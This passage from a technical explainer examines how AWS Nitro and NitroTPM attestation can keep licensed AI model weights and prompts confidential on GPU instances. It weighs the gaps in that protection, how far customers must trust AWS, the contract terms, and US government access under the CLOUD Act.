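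1. The instance's firmware loads a single boot file, called a Unified Kernel Image. It contains the Linux kernel, the first files the kernel needs to start, and the kernel's command line, a short text with startup settings.
2. Before running the file, the firmware hashes it and extends PCR 4 with the result.
3. The kernel reads its command line, which includes a hash of the root file system. This file system holds the operating system, the GPU driver and the model server.
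4. A Linux feature called dm-verity checks the file system against that hash.

The build tool produces the hash in step 3 by hashing each block of the file system, then hashing those hashes until one value remains. If a hospital administrator copies the image and changes one line in the model server's settings, the altered block no longer matches the hash on the command line, so the kernel cannot read it. Putting the new hash on the command line would change the boot file, and therefore PCR 4.

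The AWS speakers recommend checking at least PCR 4, PCR 7 and PCR 12. PCR 7 records the Secure Boot policy, which determines whose signatures the firmware accepts on boot files. Checking only PCR 7 would be too loose, because many different images can carry an accepted signature. On Linux, PCR 12 generally records startup settings that come from outside the boot file. If unchecked, these settings could weaken an approved image.

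An instance has to start in the same state every time, or its measurements will stop matching. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* therefore recommends a read-only root file system, erofs. The instance can still write files, but they stay in memory and disappear when it restarts.

### Building the image

The AWS procedure uses its Amazon Linux 2023 operating system and KIWI NG, an open-source tool that builds machine images:

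1. Choose an instance type that supports NitroTPM. The list in AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* contains only virtual instances, so a customer who rents bare metal to avoid the AWS hypervisor gives up this form of attestation.
2. Write an image description, an XML file that specifies the operating system, packages, kernel settings and setup scripts. AWS provides a sample that already locks out administrators.
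3. Add the model server and GPU driver, and remove everything the server doesn't need.
4. Build the image and run a tool called nitro-tpm-pcr-compute on its boot file. The tool prints the reference measurements, which are the values an unaltered instance should report.
5. Register the image with NitroTPM switched on. AWS's *Enable a Linux AMI for NitroTPM* warns that customers have to do this through the RegisterImage API and can't add NitroTPM to an image later.
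6. Launch a test instance, request an attestation document, and compare its measurements with the reference values.

Step 3 determines whether the server is closed to administrators. Yap advises leaving the SSH login program out of the image, since a program that is switched off can be switched on again. The sample image description in the demonstration also excludes EC2 Instance Connect and the Systems Manager agent, two other ways for administrators to open a session on an instance.

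AWS also recommends a firewall inside the instance, read-only storage, and an interface that accepts only authenticated, authorized and logged requests. AWS takes the same approach with its own Nitro servers, where staff cannot log in and can run only a fixed list of commands. A customer who copies this approach has to make sure that no permitted command returns the model's weights.

Some ways to run commands on an instance are easy to overlook because they don't involve logging in. For example, many Linux images include cloud-init, which runs a script supplied by whoever launches the instance. The script isn't part of the image, so an administrator could use it to run commands as root without changing PCR 4. The model's owner should remove cloud-init or make sure it ignores such scripts.

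If the server writes decrypted weights to an EBS volume, the hospital's administrators can snapshot the volume and read the weights on another machine. The weights should stay in memory or go to a disk that the instance encrypts with a key that never leaves the instance. A server that decrypts a 400 GB model into a file in memory needs at least 400 GB of ordinary memory in addition to the GPU memory.

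### A model owner and a customer with secrets from each other

AWS demonstrated the system with two parties. A company has spent heavily on training a model and doesn't want its customer to copy the weights. The customer wants to use the model on confidential records and doesn't want the company to see them. The company would receive the records if it hosted the model, and the customer could copy the weights if it hosted the model on an ordinary server.

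The solution is to run the model in the customer's AWS account on an instance that neither party can enter. In the demonstration, this was a G5 instance with an NVIDIA A10G GPU. The openly available Mistral 7B model, about 4 GB on disk, stood in for the secret one. The process is roughly this:

1. The company builds the image, records its measurements and gives the customer the recipe.
2. It encrypts and uploads the weights, and restricts its AWS KMS key to instances with the approved measurements, as it would for an enclave.
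3. The customer launches the image in its own account. The instance proves its measurements to KMS, receives the data key and loads the model onto the GPU.
4. The instance hashes the decrypted weights and extends PCR 15 with the result.
5. The customer's software requests a new attestation document, checks it, and sends encrypted prompts to the instance.

Each party controls different keys and has different things to check:

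| Key or measurement | Who holds or checks it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| KMS key | The company controls it in its own account | Decrypts the data key for approved instances |
| Data key | The company generates it, and the attested instance receives it | Decrypts the weights |
| Instance's private key | Only the attested instance has it | Decrypts the reply from KMS, and can also protect prompts |
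| PCR 4, PCR 7 and PCR 12 | KMS checks them for the company, and the customer's software checks them for the customer | Identify the image and its startup settings |
| PCR 15 | The customer's software checks it | Identifies the model |

A wrong measurement is inconvenient but safe for the company. KMS does not release the data key, so the customer cannot decrypt the file, even if only the GPU driver changed.

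The customer gets no such automatic protection, so its own software has to check the document before sending a prompt. If the developers skip this step, prompts will go to whatever server answers. The check should include a fresh random challenge, which AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (2025) calls a nonce. KMS doesn't use the nonce, but it encrypts its reply with the public key in the document, so a thief who resends an old document can't read the reply.

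A login service left in the image is much worse than a wrong measurement, because everything appears to work. The service was there when the company calculated the reference values, so the measurements match and KMS releases the key. The customer's administrator can then log in and copy the weights from memory. An administrator with root access could also request a new attestation document containing their own public key and use that document to obtain the data key. The company should therefore try to break into the image before approving its measurements.

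The customer has a similar problem with the company's software. The company can't log in to an instance in the customer's account, but it wrote the model server, which could send the customer's prompts out of the instance. Attestation would confirm only that the instance was running the software the company had supplied.

The customer can read the recipe, rebuild the image and check whether the measurements match. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce an identical image. The AWS speakers built the demonstration with both KIWI NG and Nix, and said that only Nix offers reproducible builds.

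Rebuilding doesn't help if the company keeps its code secret. The AWS engineer suggests treating private code as data, which means encrypting it and releasing the key after attestation, as with the weights. But the customer can't inspect encrypted code, so it has less assurance about what the code does. The customer's best protection then is to control the network. It can let the instance reach KMS and the company's storage while the model loads, then block all outgoing connections before sending any prompts. Leaving the storage connection open would be risky, because the model server could hide part of a prompt in the name of a file it requests, and that name would appear in the company's logs.

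The software inside the image calculates the weight hash stored in PCR 15, so the value means nothing unless the customer trusts that software. For a public model such as Mistral 7B, the customer could compare the value with the hash of the public file. If the weights are secret, the customer can only confirm that they match the ones the company declared or the ones the customer tested last month. That check would still reveal an unannounced switch to a cheaper model.

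The same arrangement works for more than two parties. In Yap's example, several cancer centers train a model on their own patients' data and send only the weights to a central server, which combines them. If that server is an attested instance, each center can check that none of the others can read its weights before sending them.

### What the attestation document leaves out

The NitroTPM document contains measurements of the instance's software, along with identifying information, a certificate chain and optional fields for a public key, a nonce and other data. AWS doesn't describe any field for the GPU's identity or firmware. PCR 4 covers the GPU driver because it is part of the root file system, but the firmware is on the GPU itself.

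Yap said in his talk that the GPU and AI chip are "within the protected boundary" of the instance and that NitroTPM measures everything about the instance at launch. The first statement reasonably describes which virtual machine controls the GPU. But nothing in the AWS documentation suggests that the measurements in the second include the GPU's firmware.

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU's signed report fills this gap. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* lists a dedicated verifier for these reports and the minimum firmware versions for Hopper GPUs. On an attested EC2 instance, the approved software could read the GPU's model and firmware version from the driver and put them in the attestation document's optional data field. This would catch an outdated GPU, but it wouldn't prove that the values were correct, because the GPU wouldn't have signed them.

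This gap is fairly small for the company licensing its model to a hospital. The hospital's administrators can't touch the hardware or log in to the instance, so they have no obvious way to replace the GPU's firmware. The gap is more serious for someone worried about tampering by AWS, by a previous tenant, or in the supply chain.

The measurements also reflect only the initial boot state, as AWS explains, so even a new attestation document will contain the same measurements after an attacker has taken over the model server.

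Attestation doesn't encrypt anything on the GPU, and the always-on memory encryption that AWS describes is a CPU feature. The H100's confidential mode also leaves GPU memory unencrypted, so a customer who chooses AWS loses little GPU memory protection.

A large model is usually split across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results for every token they generate over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. AWS doesn't document encryption of these connections on any current instance. On an eight-GPU P6-B200 used by one customer, tapping them would require physical access to the server.

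P6e-GB200 UltraServers join several instances through NVLink and, according to AWS, come in sizes from 36 to 72 GPUs. Two customers with 36 GPUs each might therefore share a rack designed for 72, and their separation would then also depend on how AWS configures the NVLink switches. AWS doesn't explain this in its launch announcements.

An attestation document covers only one instance, so a model spread over several instances needs several documents. The AWS speakers suggest that services can attest to each other before they exchange data. In a distributed model, each instance should check the others before sending them any weights. Otherwise an administrator could add an unlocked instance to the group and collect that instance's share of the model.

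### Whether AWS offers NVIDIA's confidential mode

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any P5, P6 or P7 instance lets customers use NVIDIA's confidential mode. AWS's documents and announcements consistently attribute GPU security to Nitro, though AWS doesn't explicitly rule out customer use of the mode.

| Instances | AI chip | Listed for NitroTPM in July 2026? | NVIDIA's confidential mode |
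|---|---|---|---|
| P5, P5e and P5en | NVIDIA H100 or H200 | Yes | No public evidence |
| P6-B200 and P6-B300 | NVIDIA Blackwell or Blackwell Ultra | Yes | No public evidence |
| P6e-GB200 | NVIDIA Grace Blackwell | Yes | No public evidence |
| P6e-GB300 | NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Ultra | No | No public evidence |
| P7-Rubin and P7-VeraRubin | NVIDIA Rubin | Launched later | No public evidence |
| Trn2 and Trn2u | AWS Trainium2 | Yes | Not applicable |
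| Trn3 | AWS Trainium3 | No | Not applicable |

The NitroTPM column comes from the AWS documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, and support may differ in other regions. The column doesn't quite match the claim in Yap's joint talk that instance attestation works "across all of our instance types". The list omits the P6e-GB300, which AWS launched in December 2025, seven months before this version of the list, so the omission probably isn't just a delay in updating the page. It also omits the older P4 GPU instances, which AWS included in its 2024 statement about operator access. Anyone planning to use a missing type should test attestation before designing a service around it.

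The strongest evidence about confidential mode concerns the CPU. NVIDIA's release notes pair the mode with a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* lists support on shared servers only for certain sizes of the M6a, C6a and R6a instances in Ohio and Ireland, none of which has a GPU.

Many AWS GPU servers use Intel processors instead. AWS (2026) says the P6-B200 has Emerald Rapids processors, which support TDX, and NVIDIA's release notes list confidential mode on the B200 as generally available. The instance's CPUs and GPUs therefore seem capable of running the mode. But a customer can't turn it on unless the hypervisor provides a protected virtual machine, and AWS hasn't announced TDX for these instances.

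The newest servers are similar. NVIDIA advertises rack-wide confidential computing for its Vera Rubin NVL72, the system used in the P7-VeraRubin UltraServers, but a cloud provider has to enable it. In the launch speech that Haranas reported, Garman credited Nitro for the security of NVIDIA GPUs on AWS.

Other statements fit this pattern. NVIDIA's *Accelerate Innovation in the Cloud* also credits Nitro for the security of the G7e instances, although their RTX Pro 6000 GPUs support confidential mode. On an NVIDIA earnings call in May 2026, reported in The Stack's *Unsatisfied with AWS’s choice of 850+ EC2 instances types?*, executives mentioned confidential computing when discussing Blackwell GPUs at Google, but talked about the number of GPUs and networking when discussing AWS. In his slides for the 2026 Confidential Computing Summit, an obvious place to announce the feature, Wilson presented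 Nitro and Attestable AMIs as the AWS protection for AI workloads.

A customer can check whether an instance's GPU is in confidential mode by running the "conf-compute" command of nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool.

AWS documentation doesn't describe an equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode for Trainium. Trn2 instances support NitroTPM, so a customer can attest the software that controls the chip, but AWS doesn't describe a signed report from the chip itself.

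### The 2024 plans for Blackwell

In March 2024, AWS and NVIDIA announced something closer to a confidential GPU. Amazon's *AWS and NVIDIA Extend Collaboration to Advance Generative AI Innovation* (2024) described three protections for instances with NVIDIA's GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with a Grace CPU:

- The GB200 would encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs.
- AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) would encrypt traffic between servers.
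- A Nitro Enclave would receive keys from AWS KMS and pass them directly to the GB200, without exposing them to the customer's instance.

The last of these would have significantly helped model owners, because the company's weights could have reached the GPU while the hospital's administrators kept their normal access to the rest of the server. With instance attestation, the company has to lock the administrators out of the whole instance because the weights pass through the instance's memory.

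AWS launched the P6e-GB200 in July 2025. In the launch post, AWS described its security only in terms of Nitro and did not mention NVLink encryption or enclaves that pass keys to the GPU. Five months later, the AWS engineer in Kazuya's transcript said that enclaves have no access to GPUs and recommended instance attestation instead. AWS does offer encryption between servers on several GPU instances. The other two protections appear not to have reached customers, although neither company has publicly said it canceled them.

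The 2024 announcement also claimed that NCC Group had "independently verified" Nitro's protection of customer code and data on both the customer and AWS sides. NCC Group's 2023 review didn't examine GPUs, enclaves or protection from a customer's own administrators, so the claim shouldn't count as evidence about the GB200.

### Prompts in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock customers have no instance to configure or attest. They rely on what AWS says about Mantle, the software that runs the models. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, Mantle now serves every Bedrock model, whichever of the service's two endpoints a customer uses.

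AWS claims that nobody working for AWS, the customer or the model's developer can access prompts or answers in Mantle. AWS says its staff cannot sign in to the servers because they have no SSH, Session Manager or serial consoles. Staff manage the system through automation and a limited set of commands. Prompts travel to Mantle over an encrypted connection, and Mantle accepts only signed software updates.

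This is a stronger promise than Bedrock's baseline. Under that baseline, AWS says, operators have only the access they need for a task, and AWS logs and audits any access to systems that process customer data. A dishonest employee with a legitimate task could misuse this access, whereas AWS says that with Mantle it has removed the technical means of access.

AWS uses EC2 instance attestation inside Mantle, including for the services that handle model weights and prompts. Unlike in the two-party example, AWS builds the software, decides which measurements are acceptable and checks them. This can help AWS detect an altered server, but it gives customers no evidence of their own. AWS hasn't described a way for Bedrock customers to obtain the attestation documents, and they would also need the software or an independent review of it to know what the measurements meant.

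Customers should also look at what happens to prompts outside the model. Bedrock's Responses API stores responses by default so that a conversation can continue, and a customer who doesn't need this should turn it off. Cross-region inference can send a prompt to another part of the world. The built-in web search may send words from a confidential prompt to a search service. None of these features requires an AWS employee to read anything, so a prompt could end up somewhere the customer didn't expect even if AWS keeps its operator-access promise.

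## What customers must still trust AWS for

A company that licenses its model to a hospital can use attestation to keep the weights from the hospital's administrators, but not from AWS, because AWS produces the attestation. Most criticism of Nitro starts from this fact. It applies to both enclaves and attested GPU instances, and it doesn't assume AWS has done anything wrong.

### The critics' argument

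If AWS itself decided to steal the company's weights, it could write a hypervisor that copies an instance's memory, sign it and install it on the server the hospital is using. The hospital would launch the approved image, and the measurements would be correct because nobody had changed the image. AWS would sign the attestation document, and AWS KMS would match the measurements and release the key. The instance would then decrypt the weights, and the hypervisor would copy them.

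Every check in this example passes, because AWS controls nearly everything the checks rely on:

| Task | Who does it on a Nitro server | Can the customer choose someone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Design the Nitro Cards and Nitro Security Chip | AWS | No |
| Write and sign the firmware and hypervisor | AWS | No |
| Decide when to update them | AWS | No |
| Sign attestation documents | AWS | No |
| Check attestation documents | Usually AWS KMS | Yes, by running its own key service |
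| Design the CPU | Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or, for Graviton, AWS | Yes, by choosing another instance type |
| Build the software inside the instance | The customer or its supplier | Yes |

Choosing an Intel or AMD processor doesn't help on an ordinary instance, since neither company vouches for the hypervisor that runs on it.

Some independent researchers consider the need to trust AWS disqualifying. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared the confidential computing services of AWS, Microsoft and Google but left out Nitro Enclaves, because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider, and their threat model treats the provider as untrusted. They also excluded NitroTPM because it runs outside the virtual machine, so customers who use it must trust the hypervisor. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) makes the same objection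 to the virtual security modules of all three clouds.

Competitors also make this argument. In *VeriSMo*, Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) describe the aim of confidential computing as removing the cloud provider from the trusted computing base. Most of them work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells a rival cloud. Phala, a smaller competitor, advertises its service as an alternative to "centralized AWS control". Their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but a customer should look for independent support before believing a competitor's factual claims about Nitro.

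The AWS reply is Wilson's point that confidential computing always requires trust. Wilson says the engineer's job is to make that trust justified, and he dismisses claims without assurance as "veneer security". He is right that a TEE doesn't remove the need for trust. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists what SEV-SNP users still trust, including AMD, its firmware and the cloud company as the server's physical host.

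But the number of companies that would have to cooperate in a theft also matters. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (2025) concludes that it would be extremely hard for a cloud provider and a chip maker to conspire to defeat a TEE, and even harder for them to keep it secret. With Nitro, AWS fills both roles and would not need a second company's help. The agency doesn't draw this conclusion, and its brief describes Nitro Enclaves favorably.

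### A rogue employee, a coding error and a company decision

How much the critics' argument matters depends on what the customer thinks might go wrong at AWS.

Nitro protects best against a rogue employee because, according to AWS, its operators have no command that can reach customer data. NCC Group found no gaps in this design but didn't test whether AWS had built it correctly. An employee would also have to get new code past reviewers and automated checks, so the malicious hypervisor example is unrealistic for one person acting alone.

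Customers must trust AWS to protect the key that signs attestation documents. An insider who could use this key might forge a document containing the approved measurements and the insider's own public key. AWS KMS would then encrypt the data key so that the insider could read it. The insider would also need AWS credentials that the company's key policy accepts and a copy of the encrypted weights. None of the seven claims that NCC Group reviewed covers attestation. A customer with very valuable weights should ask AWS who can use the signing key and whether one person can use it alone.

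A coding error is harder for the design to rule out, because even an honest and careful company can make one. It could also expose the weights to the hospital's administrators, whom attestation is supposed to keep out. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (Trail of Bits, 2024) explains that the hypervisor has to clear an enclave's memory before returning it to the parent instance. If a bug made the hypervisor skip this step, an administrator on the parent might find pieces of the model in that memory. The enclave's measurements would still be correct because the bug would be outside the enclave.

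AWS reduces this risk by keeping the hypervisor small and, on Graviton5 servers, by proving important parts of the isolation code correct. Outside experts can do less to help because most of the code is private. The security consultancy Trail of Bits has studied enclaves closely, and its guide to their attack surface advises developers on matters such as randomness, side channels and time. That advice can prevent mistakes in the customer's software, but it isn't an audit of the hypervisor.

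TEEs have the same problem, since somebody has to write their firmware and supporting software too. While proving their own security module correct, Zhou and colleagues identified a subtle requirement for keeping a virtual machine confidential, and found that AMD had overlooked it in its equivalent module. A customer worried mainly about honest mistakes should therefore give more weight to how thoroughly outsiders have checked each system than to whether AWS wrote the code.

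Nitro protects least against AWS deciding, as a company, to steal a customer's data, because AWS controls its own safeguards. The main protection is that AWS has a strong business reason not to do this. Customers pay it to run their most sensitive systems, and proof that it had secretly copied one customer's data could drive many others away. AWS would also need several engineers to cooperate, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist.

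Wilson's slides support this point by quoting Corey Quinn, a consultant and longtime critic of AWS. Quinn writes that he has financial and personal reasons not to trust the company but that it takes security and privacy "deadly seriously". A critic's praise is more credible than a partner's, but it is evidence of AWS's reputation and past conduct, not of what a future hypervisor will do.

These incentives make routine spying on customers very unlikely. They are less reassuring if a government orders AWS to copy one customer's data and tell no one. AWS would face penalties for refusing, and it might expect the public never to find out if it complied. A company with ordinary business data can reasonably decide that this risk is too small to worry about, but a company whose model a government might want has to take it more seriously.

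### Whether Nitro counts as a TEE

The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition requires a TEE that is both attested and hardware-based. An ordinary, unattested Nitro instance doesn't meet the attestation requirement, even though AWS describes its confidential computing as always on. A Nitro Enclave or an instance with NitroTPM can provide attestation, so the dispute about them is whether they count as hardware-based.

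The consortium excludes only TEEs whose roots of trust are entirely software. AWS says the AWS Nitro Security Chip gives the system a hardware root of trust, so it can reasonably argue that Nitro is not excluded. Critics can answer that the chip checks and protects firmware, while a software hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart.

Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, point out that the consortium never formally defines "hardware-based", and that it is unclear whether firmware counts. They use a broader definition, under which a TEE needs only some help from hardware, and write that Nitro Enclaves "may be considered a form of hardware-backed TEE" by that standard. But they say it isn't clear what the Nitro hardware contributes to an enclave's protection, and they include enclaves partly because others in the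 field generally do.

The definition of a TEE is similarly ambiguous about whether it has to keep out the cloud operator. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that hardware protection makes it possible to remove service providers and their administrators from the parties a customer must trust. But it also says that projects may adopt different trust models for a server's owner and operator. Critics can cite the first statement and AWS the second. The critics seem closer to the definition's purpose, because the consortium gives the removal of trusted parties as a reason for requiring hardware.

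Other organizations often count Nitro enclaves as confidential computing without examining who has to trust whom. The Swiss agency describes them as a way to isolate sensitive components "in line with confidential computing principles", and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists them alongside AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX. These publications show how people use the term, but they don't establish whether AWS can read an enclave.

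These examples are also about enclaves, which can't use a GPU. The case for calling an attested GPU instance a TEE is weaker. In the consortium's comparison, a typical TPM protects keys, whereas a TEE protects data and code in general. On a GPU instance, NitroTPM reports which software started, and the hypervisor protects the weights.

For most customers, whether Nitro counts as a TEE matters less than whether they can accept AWS as a trusted party, unless a regulator or contract requires a TEE. Eisoldt and colleagues cite gematik, a German certification body that requires TEEs for several health services, including electronic patient records. Gematik also requires that the infrastructure provider be technically unable to build user profiles or access the cryptographic keys. A supplier in that market should ask gematik whether Nitro is acceptable before building anything on it.

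Customers may still have to trust the cloud provider when they use a service labeled as a TEE, too. In a March 2025 study, Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major providers they examined kept control of critical software. Microsoft's SEV-SNP virtual machines depended on a closed-source layer that customers couldn't check. On AWS's SEV-SNP instances, customers could rebuild and verify the virtual firmware. But customers still had to trust AWS because an AWS tool modified the machine image before launch and the hardware's report didn't cover the operating system.

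*What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, criticizes every major cloud company for telling customers that "even the infrastructure provider cannot access your data". A buyer should ask each company which evidence for this claim comes from someone else.

### Checking attestation outside AWS KMS

The company with the licensed model can stop relying on KMS to check attestation by running a key service in its own data center. That service would check the attestation document before sending the instance the data key for the weights.

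This removes some of the dependence on AWS. A mistake in KMS, or in the company's KMS policy, can no longer release the key. The company has its own record of every release and can refuse new ones at once, for example if it learns of a serious flaw in Nitro. AWS also can't hand over the key if it has never had it. If the company uploads only encrypted weights, AWS can't read the stored copy until an instance receives the key.

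Attestation doesn't protect against a malicious hypervisor, however. AWS signs the attestation document, so the key service only confirms that AWS vouches for the instance. Once the instance has the key, it holds the decrypted weights in its memory, where the hypervisor could copy them, so the theft in the earlier example would still work.

To avoid trusting the provider, a customer would have to check every part of the chain of trust independently. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) explains that this requires open formats for the evidence and preferably open-source firmware. A Nitro customer can rebuild its own machine image and compare the measurements. It can't do the same for the hypervisor or the firmware on the Nitro Cards, because AWS hasn't published all of their code and doesn't describe the attestation document as including measurements of them. Publishing the code would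 help researchers find bugs, but customers would still need evidence from someone other than AWS that their server was running it.

Other designs get that evidence from the chip maker. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI models without revealing either the model or the tests, relies on an attestation report signed by a key rooted in the CPU vendor's hardware. Zhou and colleagues' security module runs inside the protected virtual machine and records the customer's software much as NitroTPM does, but its report includes a statement about the module itself, signed by AMD's hardware. A dishonest hypervisor could block such a report but shouldn't be able to forge it.

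AWS offers a partial alternative, External Key Store, which lets customers keep their KMS keys in a key manager outside AWS. AWS (2023) presents it mainly as a way to comply with rules that require keys to be stored outside its data centers, and says that KMS already prevents staff from accessing customer keys. A customer that lost confidence in AWS could use an external key store to cut off future decryption. But applications still send their requests through KMS, so using an external key store isn't the same as checking attestation independently, and it doesn't protect data that an instance has already decrypted.

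A separate key service is worth considering for a company that wants to control each release of its weights and can maintain the checks itself. A company that distrusts AWS itself would gain very little from running one and would do better with hardware that another company attests.

### What the contract gives the customer

In May 2023, AWS wrote the restriction on operator access into its Service Terms, which apply to all customers. In section 96 of the current terms, AWS (2026) states that "AWS personnel do not have access to Your Content" on Nitro instances. It adds that staff have no technical means to read, copy or change content on an instance or on an encrypted EBS volume attached to it. AWS also commits to authenticating, authorizing and logging all use of the administrative APIs.

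The wording is strong, but it covers only AWS personnel, whereas AWS's technical documentation rules out access by any "system or person". It is in the present tense and doesn't commit AWS to keeping the same design. It also doesn't mention GPUs, although data on an instance's GPU would probably count as content on the instance.

Section 96 also doesn't specify what happens if AWS breaks it. For that, a customer has to turn to the general Customer Agreement from AWS (2026), which offers surprisingly little:

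- **Leaving.** The customer can end the agreement if AWS doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days of receiving notice. This adds little, because customers can close their accounts at any time for any reason.
- **Refunds.** Payments for reserved capacity are generally nonrefundable. The Service Terms provide a partial refund for some reservations if AWS ends the agreement without cause, but they don't mention one for a customer who leaves over a breach.
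- **Damages.** AWS excludes liability for lost profits, indirect losses and the value of the customer's content. It limits any remaining liability to what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months.

Suppose a company spent $100 million training a model and pays AWS $3 million a year for GPU instances. If an AWS employee stole the weights, the agreement would bar claims for the model's value and for profits lost to competitors. The company could try to recover other losses, perhaps including the cost of investigating the theft, but no more than $3 million in total. Some countries don't let companies limit their liability for certain kinds of wrongdoing, and the agreement makes an exception for this.

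The agreement also provides the services "as is" and disclaims all warranties. A customer could argue that this doesn't cancel section 96, since the Service Terms take priority where the two documents conflict. That argument might establish a breach, but it is less likely to remove the limit on damages, because nothing in section 96 conflicts with that limit. A lawyer would need to consider the law that governs the particular contract.

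Proving a breach could be difficult. AWS keeps the logs of its administrative commands, and customers have no right to physical access to its servers. The agreement also forbids them to reverse engineer AWS services, except where the law protects their right to do so. A customer who suspected that the hypervisor was copying memory would have few ways to check without AWS's help.

AWS can change the terms by posting a new version on its website, and the change takes effect immediately. It promises 12 months' notice, with some exceptions, before it discontinues a material function of a service, but it's unclear from the agreement whether the lack of operator access is such a function. For maintenance, AWS only has to make reasonable efforts to announce scheduled work, and it doesn't have to announce emergency work. Customers therefore can't count on being told about a change to the hypervisor.

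In its terms, AWS agrees not to use a customer's content to compete with the customer's products. This should matter to AI companies because Amazon develops its own AI models, so it competes with some of the companies that store their weights on AWS.

The contract is therefore more useful as a deterrent than as insurance. AWS would take a legal risk by making a false statement in a contract with every customer, and a proven breach would badly hurt its business even if the damages it owed were small. Large customers can sometimes negotiate their own agreements. A large customer with valuable model weights should ask for a much higher limit on damages for a breach of section 96, a refund of its prepaid capacity, and notice before AWS weakens the restriction.

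### What US law can require

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, settled a dispute about whether US investigators could obtain data stored abroad. A provider under US jurisdiction may have to produce data it controls, wherever that data is stored. Michael Punke, an AWS vice president, has pointed out that the law also covers foreign companies with an office or subsidiary in the United States, so a European cloud provider isn't automatically exempt.

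Under the CLOUD Act, investigators need a warrant from an independent judge to obtain the content of a customer's data. The judge must find probable cause that a crime took place and that the data contains evidence of it. Providers can challenge a request that conflicts with another country's laws. The Act also creates no new power to make them decrypt communications, according to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*.

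AWS says it tries to redirect investigators to the customer, notifies the customer when the law allows, and can only hand over data when it has the "technical ability" to do so. It also reports that it has disclosed no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began publishing this figure in 2020. This is good evidence that such disclosures aren't routine, but the figure doesn't cover data stored inside the United States, where many AI companies keep their models.

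If AWS's description of Nitro is correct, AWS has no existing way to hand over the contents of an instance's memory in response to a warrant, but other copies of the data may be easier to obtain. Section 96 covers instances and their encrypted EBS volumes, but not backups in a storage service, application logs or prompts that Bedrock has saved. A company can make the stored copy of its weights useless to anyone who gets it from AWS by encrypting the weights before uploading them and keeping the key outside AWS. It should be just as careful with logs and saved prompts, which people often forget.

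AWS's documents differ on whether they make exceptions for legal requirements. Section 96 has none. The Customer Agreement lets AWS access or disclose content when a law or binding government order makes this necessary. On its privacy page, AWS prohibits staff from remotely accessing customer data in EC2 and many other services, except to prevent fraud and abuse or comply with the law. These exceptions show that AWS hasn't promised to disobey a valid order if it is able to comply. They cover many services, so they aren't evidence of a secret way into Nitro servers.

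### Could a government order a change to Nitro?

European critics worry that a government might order AWS to create the access that Nitro currently lacks. AWS is technically able to do so, because it can write and install a new hypervisor.

The CLOUD Act covers data that a provider already controls, and it isn't clear that a warrant for such data could require AWS to redesign its servers. There appears to be no public case of a government ordering AWS to change Nitro to gain access to customer data.

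In the closest well-known case, the FBI obtained a court order in 2016 requiring Apple to write software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. AWS would have serious legal arguments against a similar order, but a customer can't be certain that AWS would win.

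Secret government orders are another concern. Monnier, in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*, points to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a US surveillance law, as well as the CLOUD Act. He notes that government requests are often classified and come with gag orders, and concludes that a US-controlled provider can't offer absolute legal sovereignty. That is a fair conclusion about whether sovereignty can be guaranteed, but it isn't evidence that any agency has used these powers to make AWS alter its firmware.

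AWS has tried to answer European concerns with its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centers run by a German company that Amazon owns. InfoQ (2026) reported that several practitioners were unconvinced. The consultant Sam Newman wrote that, as he understood US law, the new cloud did nothing to protect data from the US government. Marko Teklic, an IT coordinator, argued that AWS's European operations remain under US jurisdiction because the company is headquartered in the United States.

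According to *AWS parades orgs that took up its offer for Euro Sovereign Cloud*, a Microsoft executive admitted under oath to a French Senate inquiry that the company couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government. The CLOUD Act applies to both Microsoft and AWS, so a customer doesn't escape it by moving to Azure.

The separate German company could still make a practical difference, so a customer should ask whether its staff can inspect, delay or refuse a Nitro update from the United States. If they can, carrying out an American order to change the hypervisor would also require the cooperation of people who work under German law. If updates install automatically, the separate company offers much less protection against such an order.

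An American order to transfer personal data could also require AWS to break European law. Fortuna (2026) explains in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* that Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recognizes such a foreign order only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Article 48 gives AWS a reason to challenge the order, but it doesn't physically prevent a transfer. The GDPR also covers only personal data, so it may not help a company mainly concerned with protecting its model's weights.

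Governments and lawyers disagree about how much these risks matter. In *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, the law firm CMS accepts that some organizations need a European sovereign cloud, but considers US-based options equally suitable for others, including some committed to European data sovereignty. France is stricter with cloud services that seek its SecNumCloud security qualification. Section 19.6 of the requirements covers protection from non-European law, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, has concluded that confidential computing isn't enough by itself to meet it.

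ANSSI's conclusion also applies to hardware TEEs, so replacing Nitro with a confidential GPU wouldn't be enough for a customer that has to satisfy section 19.6. That customer would also have to consider who owns the cloud provider and which country's courts can give the provider orders. An AI company without such a requirement could keep its most valuable weights with a provider outside US control and still use AWS for smaller models whose theft would do less harm.

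## Choosing between Nitro and confidential GPUs

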